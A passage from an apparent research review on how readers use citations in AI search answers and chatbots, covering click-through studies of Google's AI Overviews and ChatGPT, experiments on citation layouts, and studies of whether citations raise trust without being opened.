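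The 7% to 8% figure is therefore a share of clicks, while Pew's 1% is a share of visits, so the two must be converted before they can be compared. If people make 0.37 clicks per search with an overview and 7% to 8% of those clicks are on citations, they open a citation a little under three times per 100 such searches. Pew recorded about one citation click for every eight ordinary ones on pages with an overview, so citations received roughly 11% of the clicks, although this is very approximate because the 1% is rounded.

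In both studies, people divided their clicks between citations and ordinary results in roughly the same way. The number of clicks differed, at least partly because the studies counted them differently. Pew's researchers looked only at the next step after each visit, and only at pages they had found on the results page in April. The extension recorded every click as it happened.

In the April draft, participants averaged 98 searches over the two weeks. About 40 of those would have shown an overview, so the average participant opened roughly one cited page in that time.

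Click figures from a single website may look quite different. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports on a site that opted out of those features to see how much traffic it would lose. The 21% estimate covers AI Mode as well as overviews. It is also a share of one site's own clicks, which would be high for any site that Google cites often, so it is weak evidence of how often readers open citations in general.

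### Are the remaining visits better?

Google has argued that most clicks lost to its overviews are of little value. Liz Reid, its head of search, has said that overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which people open a page and leave at once, and that the remaining clicks are higher quality. Google has not published data to support this.

According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, people made extra visits when the extension hid the overviews, but time spent on the page did not differ measurably between the two groups. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with the person going back to the results, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. These results count against Reid's claim, which implies that the extra visits should have been short and disappointing.

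This is evidence against Google's explanation but does not refute every version of it. Sen acknowledged in the interview that he and Agarwal could not see whether visitors went on to buy anything, which may be what Google measures. He also said that clicks on citations were too few to analyse separately. It remains unknown whether someone who opens a citation reads the page more carefully than someone who clicks an ordinary result.

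These measures are designed for website owners, who want visitors to stay, but a person checking a source may have good reason to leave quickly. The extension would probably have recorded Checker C's eight-second look at the College of Pediatricians' page as a bounce.

In a survey at the end of the experiment, people whose overviews were hidden gave Google nearly the same ratings as the other group for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Radsch's reading is roughly that overviews do nothing for users. Agarwal was more cautious in the interview, saying that people answered the survey after two weeks and may have forgotten small conveniences. A satisfaction survey also cannot show whether people got correct answers, since someone who has accepted a wrong answer may still be satisfied.

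Lazuk's *Examining New Research* (2026) covers a second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, which came out in August. It also found fewer visits to publishers and no better experience for users.

The AI Mode group clicked even less, making 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches, with or without overviews, in the group that used Google as normal. Each AI Mode conversation counted as one search, including any follow-up questions, so the real gap may be wider. The AI Mode group's satisfaction was also more than a point lower on a five-point scale.

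But many people in this group dropped out, either by uninstalling the extension or by installing a second one that forced Google to show plain results. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat their AI Mode figures as exploratory. Those who left probably liked AI Mode least, so the average person would probably have rated it even lower. They may also have been the most interested in visiting websites, in which case their leaving, rather than AI Mode itself, explains some of the difference in clicks.

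### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Fact checkers often start with Wikipedia when they investigate a publisher, as Checker C did. If overviews reduce visits to Wikipedia, people may check publishers this way less often.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated the effect by comparing language editions of Wikipedia. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but started doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. About 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. For about half a million articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French, the study counted the visits each version received from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024.

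The average English article received 4,222 visits per month before the change and 3,559 after it, a drop of 16%. Visits to the German versions also fell, by 11%, which overviews can hardly have caused. English articles received 5.45% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend, and 4.82% fewer than if they had followed the French one. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

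The Wikipedia figure is far smaller than the 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but the experiment measured only searches that produced an overview. The Wikipedia figure averages over all searches, including those in countries without overviews and on other search engines. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits from search would have fallen by roughly 12% to 14%. Wikipedia's high rank in ordinary results and frequent citation in overviews may explain some of the remaining gap.

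The comparison is valid only if nothing else in 2024 affected English readers more than German and French ones. The trends were similar before May, which is reassuring, but there were only five months to compare. Overviews don't harm every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention another study in which activity in Reddit communities rose after overviews were introduced.

The lost visits to Wikipedia are hard to interpret as evidence about lateral reading, mainly because people visit Wikipedia for many reasons. Most of these visits probably came from people who wanted a date or a definition, and only a few from people investigating a publisher. Wikimedia's public data record how many people arrived from a search engine, but not what they searched for.

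### Clicks out of ChatGPT

Chatbots are becoming a rival to Google for this sort of question. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests for which ChatGPT searches the web. The best browsing data on what ChatGPT's users do next are older. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses records of US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI was introducing web search to ChatGPT in stages.

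In the study, people went on to at least one outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link out of it, as far as the records show, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google.

These numbers may greatly understate how often ChatGPT users open the sources they are given. A session is a whole conversation, and many conversations are about things like rewriting an email, for which ChatGPT neither searches the web nor cites anything. The records do not show which sessions involved a search. If ChatGPT had searched in one session out of seven, about how often GPT-5.3 searched in Amani and colleagues' test, and all the visits had come from those sessions, people would have left for a website in almost 40% of them. If it had searched in six out of ten, closer to the rate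 for the older o4-mini, the figure would be 9%. Neither is an estimate of what happened, since that test used different questions and counted single prompts, but the range is too wide to infer much from the 5.4% about how often people open sources when an answer cites them.

Compared with Google, ChatGPT sent a larger share of its visitors to reference works, academic sites, software tools and sites for programmers, and a smaller share to sites that depend on advertising. Some of these people may have been checking an answer, but others were surely going to use a tool that ChatGPT had recommended.

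Shi and colleagues also looked at ordinary searching, which readers need if they want to find out about a source independently. Households searched slightly more on Google, Bing and Yahoo just after they started using ChatGPT, but five to seven months later their searches had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average. Because households choose when to start using ChatGPT, other changes in their lives may have affected these results. OpenAI created a cleaner test on February 5, 2025, when it gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account. Shi and colleagues found no overall change in those households' ordinary searching, although households that had previously searched little cut back by about a third.

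### Does less clicking mean less checking?

The browsing data do not show that people have stopped checking sources, mainly because they contain so little evidence that people used to check. Pew's participants did not click a result next on 85% of results pages without an overview. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of the searches that would have produced an overview ended without a click even when the extension hid it. Google had already been answering some questions on the results page for years, with short extracts called featured snippets.

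Many of these searches, such as those for a shop's opening hours, needed no check. Up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro cited in UCLA Anderson Review. That figure includes both people who got all they needed and people who believed something false. To separate them, researchers would have to sort searches by how much harm a wrong answer could do. The two main studies sorted them by wording or by purpose, which doesn't capture that harm, since an informational search can be about a film star's age or a drug dose.

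People also made most of the lost clicks to read a page, not to check an answer, because a search without an overview has no AI-written answer to verify. They may read the page only vertically, which misled most of the Stanford students on the College's site. An overview that spares people a visit to such a site has not stopped them from reading laterally. It may help them if it draws on better pages, but they also lose the chance to notice an odd domain name or a sales pitch.

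The data are more informative about whether readers check citation support, because doing so requires opening the cited page. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the average overview contained 13 claims, and one or two of them had no support in any cited page. If people open a citation about three times per 100 overviews, hardly anyone will discover these unsupported claims by following the links. Some may reach a cited page through its ordinary search listing instead, but people clicked less on those listings as well.

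Lateral reading is harder to find in these records. In the Pew data, people who doubted an answer and searched for the publisher's name would be grouped with people who were moving on to something else, among the two-thirds who searched again or went to an unlisted website.

If overviews often prompted people to look further, those who saw them should have searched more than those who did not. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference, but the April draft's estimate is imprecise. Within its margin of error, people with overviews could have made up to 22 more searches over the two weeks than people without them. They saw about 40 overviews in that time, so they could have made an extra search after about every second one. Ruling that out would require a larger sample, or reading the queries to identify those that look like checks.

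## How the layout of citations affects hovering and clicking

In two experiments, people opened the most sources when they had to press a button to see the list, and the fewest when hovering over a citation showed a preview. The layouts that produce the most hovering do not lead people to open the most sources.

### Where assistants put their sources

For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania put 30 questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DeepSeek, in the first week of July 2025 and recorded how each displayed its sources. All nine placed citations in the text of the answer. Six also used a sidebar, five used a footer below the answer and two used a header.

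Seven of the nine reacted when the user hovered over a citation. Five had tooltips (small labels that appear beside the pointer), and four had popovers (larger panels with more detail). Three displayed source cards.

Google and OpenAI have both rearranged their sources since then, but the changes have not always made sources easier to find. In late 2025, clicking a link icon in Google's AI Mode normally just highlighted the matching citations at the side of the screen, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links* (2025). In February 2026, Google introduced pop-ups that appear when a desktop user hovers over a group of links and list the links in that group. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced more links next to the relevant text, and a hover preview with details such as the site's name or the page's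 title.

Google added more inline links in October and aimed to place them higher up, as Gangwar reported in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (2026). But in November it was testing a version of AI Overviews with the source icons at the bottom, according to Schwartz's *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews* (2026).

ChatGPT's "Sources" button used to appear below the answer. In August 2026 it was sometimes only inside a three-dot menu, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026). Users can still click a citation in the text to open it or, on a desktop computer, hover over it for a preview. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* advises users to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer.

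*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, found that Google's overviews cited an average of 5.8 pages in the text and 7.2 in the separate source panel. The panel included every page cited in the text, so a reader who looked only at the text would have missed almost one in five of the cited pages.

### Twelve students and nine assistants

Ouyang and Narechania also ran a user study with 12 undergraduates. Each student used all nine assistants to answer assigned questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judged whether the answers were accurate. The researchers gave no instructions about sources.

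The students used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Both rates were below 25% for every assistant. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and their average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most assistants.

These rates are low for people asked to judge accuracy, but well above the 1% of visits in which Chapekis and colleagues saw people open a source cited in an overview. The rates are not directly comparable with that 1%, partly because the paper doesn't make clear whether they are shares of answers or of individual references. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer and DeepSeek 2.1, so ChatGPT may have scored higher simply because it offered more references to hover over. Twelve students are also too few to rank nine assistants that differed in their answers as well as their layouts.

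### The same sources in four layouts

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) ran a fairer test of layout by changing only the display. They recruited 394 Americans through Prolific, with equal quotas for men and women and for conservatives, moderates and liberals. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot, all running the same Perplexity model. Four versions had source cards with a page's title, domain name and a snippet. The fifth, a control, used sources to write its answers but did not display them.

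| Layout | Where the source cards appear | In view without any action | Next to the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a "Used Sources" button at the start of the answer | No | No |
| Hover card | Over the text, when the user points at a citation | No | Yes |
| Footer | In a list at the end of the answer | Yes | No |
| Sidebar | Beside the answer, each level with its citation | Yes | Yes |

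Participants had at least four exchanges with the chatbot about a disputed question and then wrote an essay of at least 50 words. The questions were whether the United States should provide universal health care, regulate social media more strictly to curb misinformation, or permit the clinical use of heritable gene editing. He and Liu told participants to look for credible and accurate information but did not require them to use the sources.

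People hovered over source cards an average of 26.7 times with the footer, 24.0 with the sidebar, 5.2 with hover cards and 3.8 with the collapsible list. Clicks were rare in every layout, and most people never clicked on a source. Average clicks per person were highest with the collapsible list (0.85) and lowest with hover cards (0.32). He and Liu did not report a significance test for this difference, so it could be due to chance.

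### When the task requires citing sources

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) reports a clearer difference in a second experiment with 372 people. The experiment used the same four layouts and three questions but left out the control. Participants now had to watch a video on how to access and verify sources in their layout before starting. They also had to cite at least four different sources in their essays, which they could do by dragging a citation or card into the text.

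The table shows averages per person. A reading session began when someone clicked on a citation or a card to read the source.

| | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over cards, 2025 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Hovers over cards, 2026 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers over citations in the text, 2026 | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Clicks on sources, 2025 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.85 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
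| Reading sessions, 2026 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total reading time, 2026 | 69 s | 23 s | 41 s | 52 s |
| Citations in the essay, 2026 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People with the collapsible list opened sources significantly more often than people with any other layout. Compared with 2025, sources got about five times as many clicks with the collapsible list and about four times as many with hover cards. The video and the need to cite sources probably account for much of this increase, so what people have to do with an answer may matter at least as much as its layout.

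But requiring citations did not ensure that people read what they cited. Participants with hover cards each had to cite at least four different sources but averaged 1.2 reading sessions, so they must have cited most of their sources without opening them.

He and Liu suggest that people who expand a hidden list then read more deeply, but the figures show more frequent reading, not longer reading. Dividing total reading time by the number of sessions gives about 15 seconds per session for the collapsible list and 18 to 20 seconds for the other layouts.

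### Why hovering is a poor measure of attention

Much of the hovering over footers and sidebars may have been accidental. Source cards take up a lot of space in these layouts, so the pointer can easily cross several as the reader scrolls. He and Liu counted each continuous hover once and do not mention a minimum length, so brushing past a card would count the same as reading it. Hovering is more likely to be deliberate with hover cards, which appear only after the user points at a small citation in the text.

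The 2026 figures give some support for this. People hovered over cards about six times as often with the sidebar as with the collapsible list, but this partly reflects how many cards were on the screen. They hovered over citations in the text more often with the collapsible list. Both kinds of hovering together came to about 41 hovers with the sidebar and 24 with the collapsible list, less than a twofold difference. People also had to move the pointer onto a card to drag it into their essay, which they did far more often with the sidebar and footer.

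Eye-tracking would be a better way than hover data to find out whether people read the cards. Hover data also leaves out people on phones, who have no pointer. Google and OpenAI both describe their hover previews as desktop features.

### Can a preview replace the visit?

He and Liu think people may have clicked less with hover cards because the cards already gave them enough detail. This fits the interviews in *When Should I Trust This?*, in which eight chatbot users looked at mock-ups of source displays. They preferred designs with excerpts from the source, because the excerpts made checking easier.

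Some people may also have clicked in the collapsible layout only to find out where a citation led, which a hover card would have shown them without a visit. Losing these visits does little harm, since people still learn which site the assistant cited. Accepting the snippet as proof is worse, because the few words the assistant chose can leave out a qualification or contradiction elsewhere on the page.

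Google expects previews to have the opposite effect. Budaraju writes that people may hesitate to click a link when they are unsure where it goes, so a preview should make them more confident about visiting. Search Engine Journal quotes a Google executive as saying the February pop-ups were "more engaging" in the company's tests. Neither statement includes click figures.

Both accounts could be right, since Google's preview may show little more than the name of a site, while He and Liu's cards included a snippet. Readers have more reason to open a page when the preview only identifies it. The experiments did not isolate the effect of the preview, because the hover card and the collapsible list also differed in other ways. Researchers would need to compare designs that differ only in whether they have a preview.

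### Effects on knowledge and agreement

Before and after the task in the 2025 experiment, participants rated their knowledge of the topic and their agreement with its central claim, such as that the government should provide universal health care. He and Liu then compared each layout with the control, which displayed no sources.

When the chatbot gave few citations, people who saw them in a footer or sidebar reported learning less than the control group, but the gap shrank as the number of citations grew. The sidebar's estimated effect on self-reported learning was −1.93 on the regression's scale, plus 0.08 for each citation, so it reaches zero at about 24 citations. The footer's effect reaches zero at about 26. Conversations in the 2026 experiment, which used the same Perplexity model, contained about 26 citations on average. If the earlier conversations were similar, the typical participant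 felt that they had learned about as much with visible sources as without them. These ratings do not measure what people actually learned.

The sidebar was the only layout that significantly increased agreement with the topic's claim (estimate = 1.89). He and Liu suggest that keeping sources next to the text may make an answer more persuasive. That would be worrying, because people rarely opened the sources.

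However, the evidence that the sidebar changed agreement is weak. The estimate of 1.89 is barely statistically significant, and the paper reports 72 such estimates, of which three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The regression also held hovering and clicking constant, although the layout affects both, so the estimate is not a simple difference between randomly assigned groups. And because these policy questions have no agreed right answer, a change in agreement does not show that the sidebar made people more likely to believe something false.

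### Sources beside the text while writing

The sidebar may be more useful to people already working with sources. In the 2026 experiment, after writing, people next went back to the citations or cards 52% of the time with the sidebar and 32% of the time with the collapsible list. With hover cards, they more often inserted a citation and kept writing.

An AI model scored the essays for skills such as combining several sources and judging the strength of evidence. Sidebar users scored lower than collapsible-list users when the chatbot gave few citations and higher when it gave many. By the paper's rounded estimates, the overall scores were equal at about 18 citations, so the sidebar may have helped slightly in a typical conversation. But He and Liu did not randomly assign the number of citations, which depended partly on what people asked and how long they continued the conversation. A well-argued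 essay is also weak evidence that its writer checked the sources, since the writer may have combined claims from several pages without opening them.

Showing people more of the evidence does not necessarily lead them to make more corrections either. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) tested a panel that matched each claim in an answer with claims and evidence from research papers. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers revised two AI-written drafts, one using the panel and the other using ordinary source highlights. They trusted the AI model less with the panel but kept about as much of its draft. They clicked on the evidence an average of 12.5 times with the panel and 8.3 times with the highlights, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

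### Which response each layout encourages

The hover card and the sidebar both encourage people to preview sources. The hover card lets people see where a claim comes from without losing their place, and they rarely click through to the source. People return to the sidebar while they write.

The footer seems to encourage people to preview sources only while the latest answer is on the screen. In the 2026 experiment, people with this layout cited far fewer sources after their fourth message, which He and Liu attribute to the trouble of scrolling back to earlier lists. The collapsible list led people to open the most sources, but it is also easy to ignore. In the 2025 experiment, when nobody had to cite anything, most people accepted the answers without opening a source, whichever layout they had.

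There is no evidence that any of the layouts led people to read laterally. He and Liu report what participants did with the chatbot, its sources and their essays, but not whether anyone looked up a source's publisher elsewhere. Some participants may have done so in another tab, perhaps after noticing a domain name on a card.

The cards would not have shown them who was behind a site like the Foundation to Battle Injustice's. Among Google's recent changes, the closest to a publisher check is a test of clickable creator and publisher names that link to Google profiles. Gangwar reports that the test covers only video results and that the profiles are available only in the United States, for creators with a sizable following. A reader could not use it to look into an obscure website.

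## Whether citations raise trust without being opened

Most people in He and Liu's first experiment never clicked on a source, but the sources may still have affected how much they believed the answers. In two experiments from 2024, people trusted AI-written answers slightly more when the answers had citations, although they seldom followed the citations. A third experiment, in 2025, showed no clear increase in trust.

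### Trust as not checking

Philosophers have an account called "trust as anti-monitoring", which treats a lack of monitoring as a sign of trust. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage instead of staying to watch the work. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, apply this account to AI, mainly in medicine. They connect the reasons for believing that a system is trustworthy with the need to monitor it during use.

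Citations make an answer easier to check, but they may also make checking seem unnecessary. Readers who never open a citation may assume that an answer would not show its sources if they didn't support it, or that other readers would have noticed any errors. Neither assumption is safe, because the possibility that someone will click does not make a language model's answer more accurate, and few readers click.

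Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, combine this account with social proof, the tendency to follow what other people appear to endorse. A citation suggests that somebody outside the chatbot backs the answer, so they expected citations to raise trust whether or not anyone opened them. They also expected the people who checked a citation to be those who trusted the answer less.

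### People asking their own questions

Ding and colleagues tested these predictions in March 2024 on 303 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website, which sent them to ChatGPT-4 and displayed up to three sentences of each reply. After reading each answer, participants rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a small numeral that showed a web address when people pointed at it. After ChatGPT replied, a program searched Google for the text of the reply and attached the top results as citations, so they had no part in producing the answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the program replaced these links with random ones from earlier participants' questions.

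Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation seems to have produced nearly all of the increase. With demographic differences held constant, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. For comparison, people trusted answers to factual questions 0.37 points more than answers to other questions.

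Participants previewed the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%), meaning they hovered over a numeral and could see the source's address. The study does not report whether anyone went on to visit a page. For the other 90% of cited answers, participants saw only the numerals before giving their rating, so any trust the citations added cannot have come from reading the sources or even recognizing a website's name.

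Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 hovered over at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 people who saw only one citation. Some of this hovering was probably accidental, as with He and Liu's footers.

People who hovered over citations gave lower ratings. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", but the result does not establish that checking lowered trust, because the researchers did not assign anyone to check. Someone who finds an answer odd is likely both to look at its source and to give it a low rating, so suspicion alone could produce the correlation. The anti-monitoring account also predicts this.

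The researchers expected people to trust the chatbot less after hovering over a random link and seeing that it cited irrelevant pages. They tracked ratings over the three questions and found no significant drop after people did this, which fits suspicion better than disillusionment. However, there were few such cases, and some people may not have looked closely at the address.

### How random links compared with no links

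According to the abstract, citations increased trust "even when the citations were random", but the full results are less clear. In the regression, trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, and only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. The paper does not test the 0.13-point difference, and a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that chance could easily produce it.

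The paper compares random citations with no citations, but only for answers where people had hovered. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, which was not a significant difference (p = .38). This comparison is weak evidence about random citations in general, because the people who hovered may have been suspicious already.

The analysis also overstates how certain the results are. It treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. Someone who rates one answer generously will probably rate the others generously too, so ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten from different people. If people's ratings were fairly consistent, the true margins of error could be about twice as wide. The 0.39-point gain from valid citations would then be barely significant, and the gap between valid and random citations would not be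 significant.

The researchers also did not score the answers for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether citations made people believe something false. Participants may have been right to trust most of the answers.

### The same text with and without references

A few days later, Li and Aral began a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). They controlled the text more tightly by having everyone read answers to the same nine queries, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. They had saved the answers in January 2024 from an early version of Google's AI Overviews.

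Li and Aral showed one group answers without references and told them that AI had written the text. They showed a second group the same text, laid out like an ordinary Google extract, and told them that AI had not written it. A third group read the text as AI-written, with clickable references. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

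Li and Aral found that references raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. Calling the text an ordinary search result instead of an AI answer raised trust by 0.04 and willingness to share by 0.14. They conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but their evidence is stronger for sharing than for trust.

Because each person gave several ratings, the researchers checked the results by repeatedly reshuffling participants among the groups to see how often chance would produce differences as large as the real ones. Chance produced differences that large in 3% of reshuffles for the effect of references on trust, but in 27% for the effect of the ordinary-search label on trust. The label's effect on sharing held up, at 2.4%.

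| Comparison | Scale | Difference in trust | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: valid citations against none | 1 to 10 | +0.39 | Probably not, but the margin of error is too narrow |
| Random citations against none | 1 to 10 | +0.13 | Quite possibly (not tested) |
| Five citations against one | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | Yes |
| Li and Aral: references against none | 1 to 7 | +0.09 | Probably not (p = .030) |
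| One bad link against all original links | 1 to 7 | −0.02 | Yes |
| Ordinary-search label against AI label | 1 to 7 | +0.04 | Yes (p = .272) |

These effects are small. Valid citations raised trust by about 0.17 standard deviations in the first experiment, and references raised it by about 0.07 standard deviations in the second. For another of Li and Aral's groups, statements were highlighted in orange if online evidence conflicted with them and in green if it supported them. This highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, a larger change than the increase from references.

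The effect of references was larger among people without a college degree than among graduates, and larger among Democrats than among Republicans. It also varied by topic, with a significant increase in trust for only three of the nine queries. One of these was about government policy to fight inflation. Google's answer wrongly recommended some measures for fighting deflation, such as increasing government spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". With nine separate comparisons, chance partly determines which ones reach significance, but the increase in trust for this answer gives no sign that the faulty source made people trust it less.

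People who saw references may have opened a few. They clicked 0.33 more times per answer than people who saw the same AI text without references, and spent about six more seconds on each page. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened about one link for every three answers, but some may have been clicks to enter ratings. The extra time and clicks were concentrated in the first few answers.

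### Do bad links cancel the gain?

Li and Aral also made faulty versions of seven of the answers by replacing one link in each. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the reference group saw three faulty answers. They trusted these only 0.02 points less than answers with the original links, and the margin of error makes a drop of much more than 0.05 unlikely. One bad link therefore did not cancel the 0.09-point gain from having references.

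Participants do not seem to have noticed the bad links. They spent the most time on the first answer they saw, so they were most likely to notice a bad link there. But those whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer about as much as other participants trusted theirs.

Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found significantly less trust with random links than with valid ones, possibly because their random links were more obviously wrong. Every link in that condition was irrelevant, on all ten questions. Someone who had asked about mortgages might hover over a citation number and see the address of a page about dogs. Li and Aral changed only one link per answer, and a broken link looks normal until someone clicks it.

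Li and Aral inserted an irrelevant page into two answers, the closest match to Ding's random links. Trust in those answers fell by only 0.01 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.14 to a rise of 0.12. Irrelevant links could therefore have cancelled the whole benefit of references without this experiment detecting it. The experiment is better evidence that numerals and titles reassure readers when links are broken than when they are irrelevant.

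But people noticing the fault cannot easily explain Ding's result either. Random and valid citations looked the same until someone hovered over them, and people did so for only about a tenth of cited answers. If those answers alone had lowered the overall average by 0.27 points, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly three points on average. But the random-citation answers that people checked averaged only about 0.6 points below all cited answers. A bad first experience could also have lowered later ratings, but the researchers looked for this and found no significant drop.

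Chance is a more likely explanation. The study compared 87 people who had random links with 110 other people who had valid ones, and the analysis overstates how much their repeated ratings reveal. People with random links also hovered less, which is odd because the numerals looked identical. They may have given up after seeing a useless address, or the two groups may have been different to begin with. Li and Aral avoided this problem by having the same people rate answers with good and bad links.

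The two studies' results may therefore be closer than they seem. In both, answers with bad links scored slightly higher than answers with no links, by a similar amount relative to the spread of ratings. If most people never find out that a link is bad, a bad link should reassure them about as much as a good one.

### What people take a citation to mean

Interviews suggest why a link can reassure someone who does not open it. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students think aloud while using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to research the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out in a city.

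In most cases, citations were enough to make the students feel they didn't need to investigate further, especially if the answer seemed plausible. One explained that once the answer gave the information needed, "I don't want to spend more time on it". Another liked citations because they offered "actual data I can trace". This student valued being able to check the sources, but the comment doesn't show that they did.

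Seymour and colleagues suggest that the students' trust came from academic work, where they had learned to expect accurate citations. Wineburg gave a similar explanation for why the historians trusted the College of Pediatricians' reference list. Students may be unusually prone to this habit, so the interviews cannot show how common it is among other people.

One student asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The student looked at a cited page and said that .org and .org.uk addresses are usually "more legitimate" and that the page came from an NHS trust. The student didn't notice that the page was about talking with people in distress until the interviewer asked what the website was about. "Sage and Thyme" was the name of a training course. The student still thought the answer was correct because excessive bleeding sounded like a possible drawback, but then began to wonder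 whether it was true.

Here the student reached the source but still missed the problem. The student decided to trust the page based on its address and publisher's name before considering what it said. Seymour and colleagues concluded from their review of the chats that a wrong footnote was just as likely to look plausible as an error in the answer. A reader who relies on plausibility will therefore miss both.

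*When Should I Trust This?* found signs of a related misunderstanding in interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29. One said a link made it seem as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research". Several saw sources as proof, but they disagreed about how many were needed. Some thought one credible source was enough, while another suggested at least ten.

The researchers also showed participants confidence indicators, such as a label or percentage showing how sure the chatbot was. One participant said a very confident answer would mean the chatbot had already verified it, and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that". This is close to the anti-monitoring account, except that the participant imagined the chatbot doing the monitoring. Others read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source.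 Some participants switched between these meanings during the interview.

Several participants had encountered fabricated or inaccessible links, and one had followed links to websites that did not exist. Such experience could make people more careful, but they gain it only by opening a bad link.

### Source icons on right and wrong answers

The same researchers then ran an experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person spent at least 30 seconds studying one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. For the plant, the right answer was to let the soil dry out before watering, and the wrong one was to water it every day.

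Some people saw source icons beneath the answer. Others saw one of three displays of the chatbot's confidence, or source icons with wording about how far the sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer.

The choice of display accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. People who saw source icons trusted the chatbot 0.16 standard deviations more than people who saw a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than the control group. The experiment therefore does not confirm that sources raise trust, but the source-icon and control groups combined included only about a fifth of the participants, probably too few to detect an increase as small as the one Li and Aral found.

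The screenshots also differed from a real answer. People could not click on the icons to check the sources, so they may have paid the icons little attention. They saw a single answer to someone else's question and did not have to act on it.

People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and incorrect ones 3.63. None of the four displays that expressed confidence helped people distinguish right and wrong answers better than the others did. High confidence made answers seem slightly more accurate than low confidence did, and the effect was the same size whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

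The researchers then told everyone whether the answer had been correct and asked again how much they would trust the chatbot. The display no longer had a significant effect (p = .115). Trust now differed by 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers, compared with less than 0.1 before.

The result shows that people will change their minds when they have better information, but it doesn't show how they would get that information on their own. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong has no need to guess from its icons. In ordinary use, nobody tells people the correct answer afterwards, so those who accept a cited answer without checking may never revise their first impression.

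The topic affected trust more than the icons did. People trusted the medical answers about a quarter of a standard deviation less than the gardening answers, with the physics answers in between. They were wary of medical answers whichever display they saw. This fits the accompanying survey, where health advice topped the list of subjects on which people wanted to know if a chatbot was unsure. Such caution is sensible, but a reader who distrusted the wrong answer about labetalol would still have needed another source to learn that the starting dose is 100 mg twice daily, not the 500 mg it gave.

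## Whether people trust the snippet or the publisher behind it

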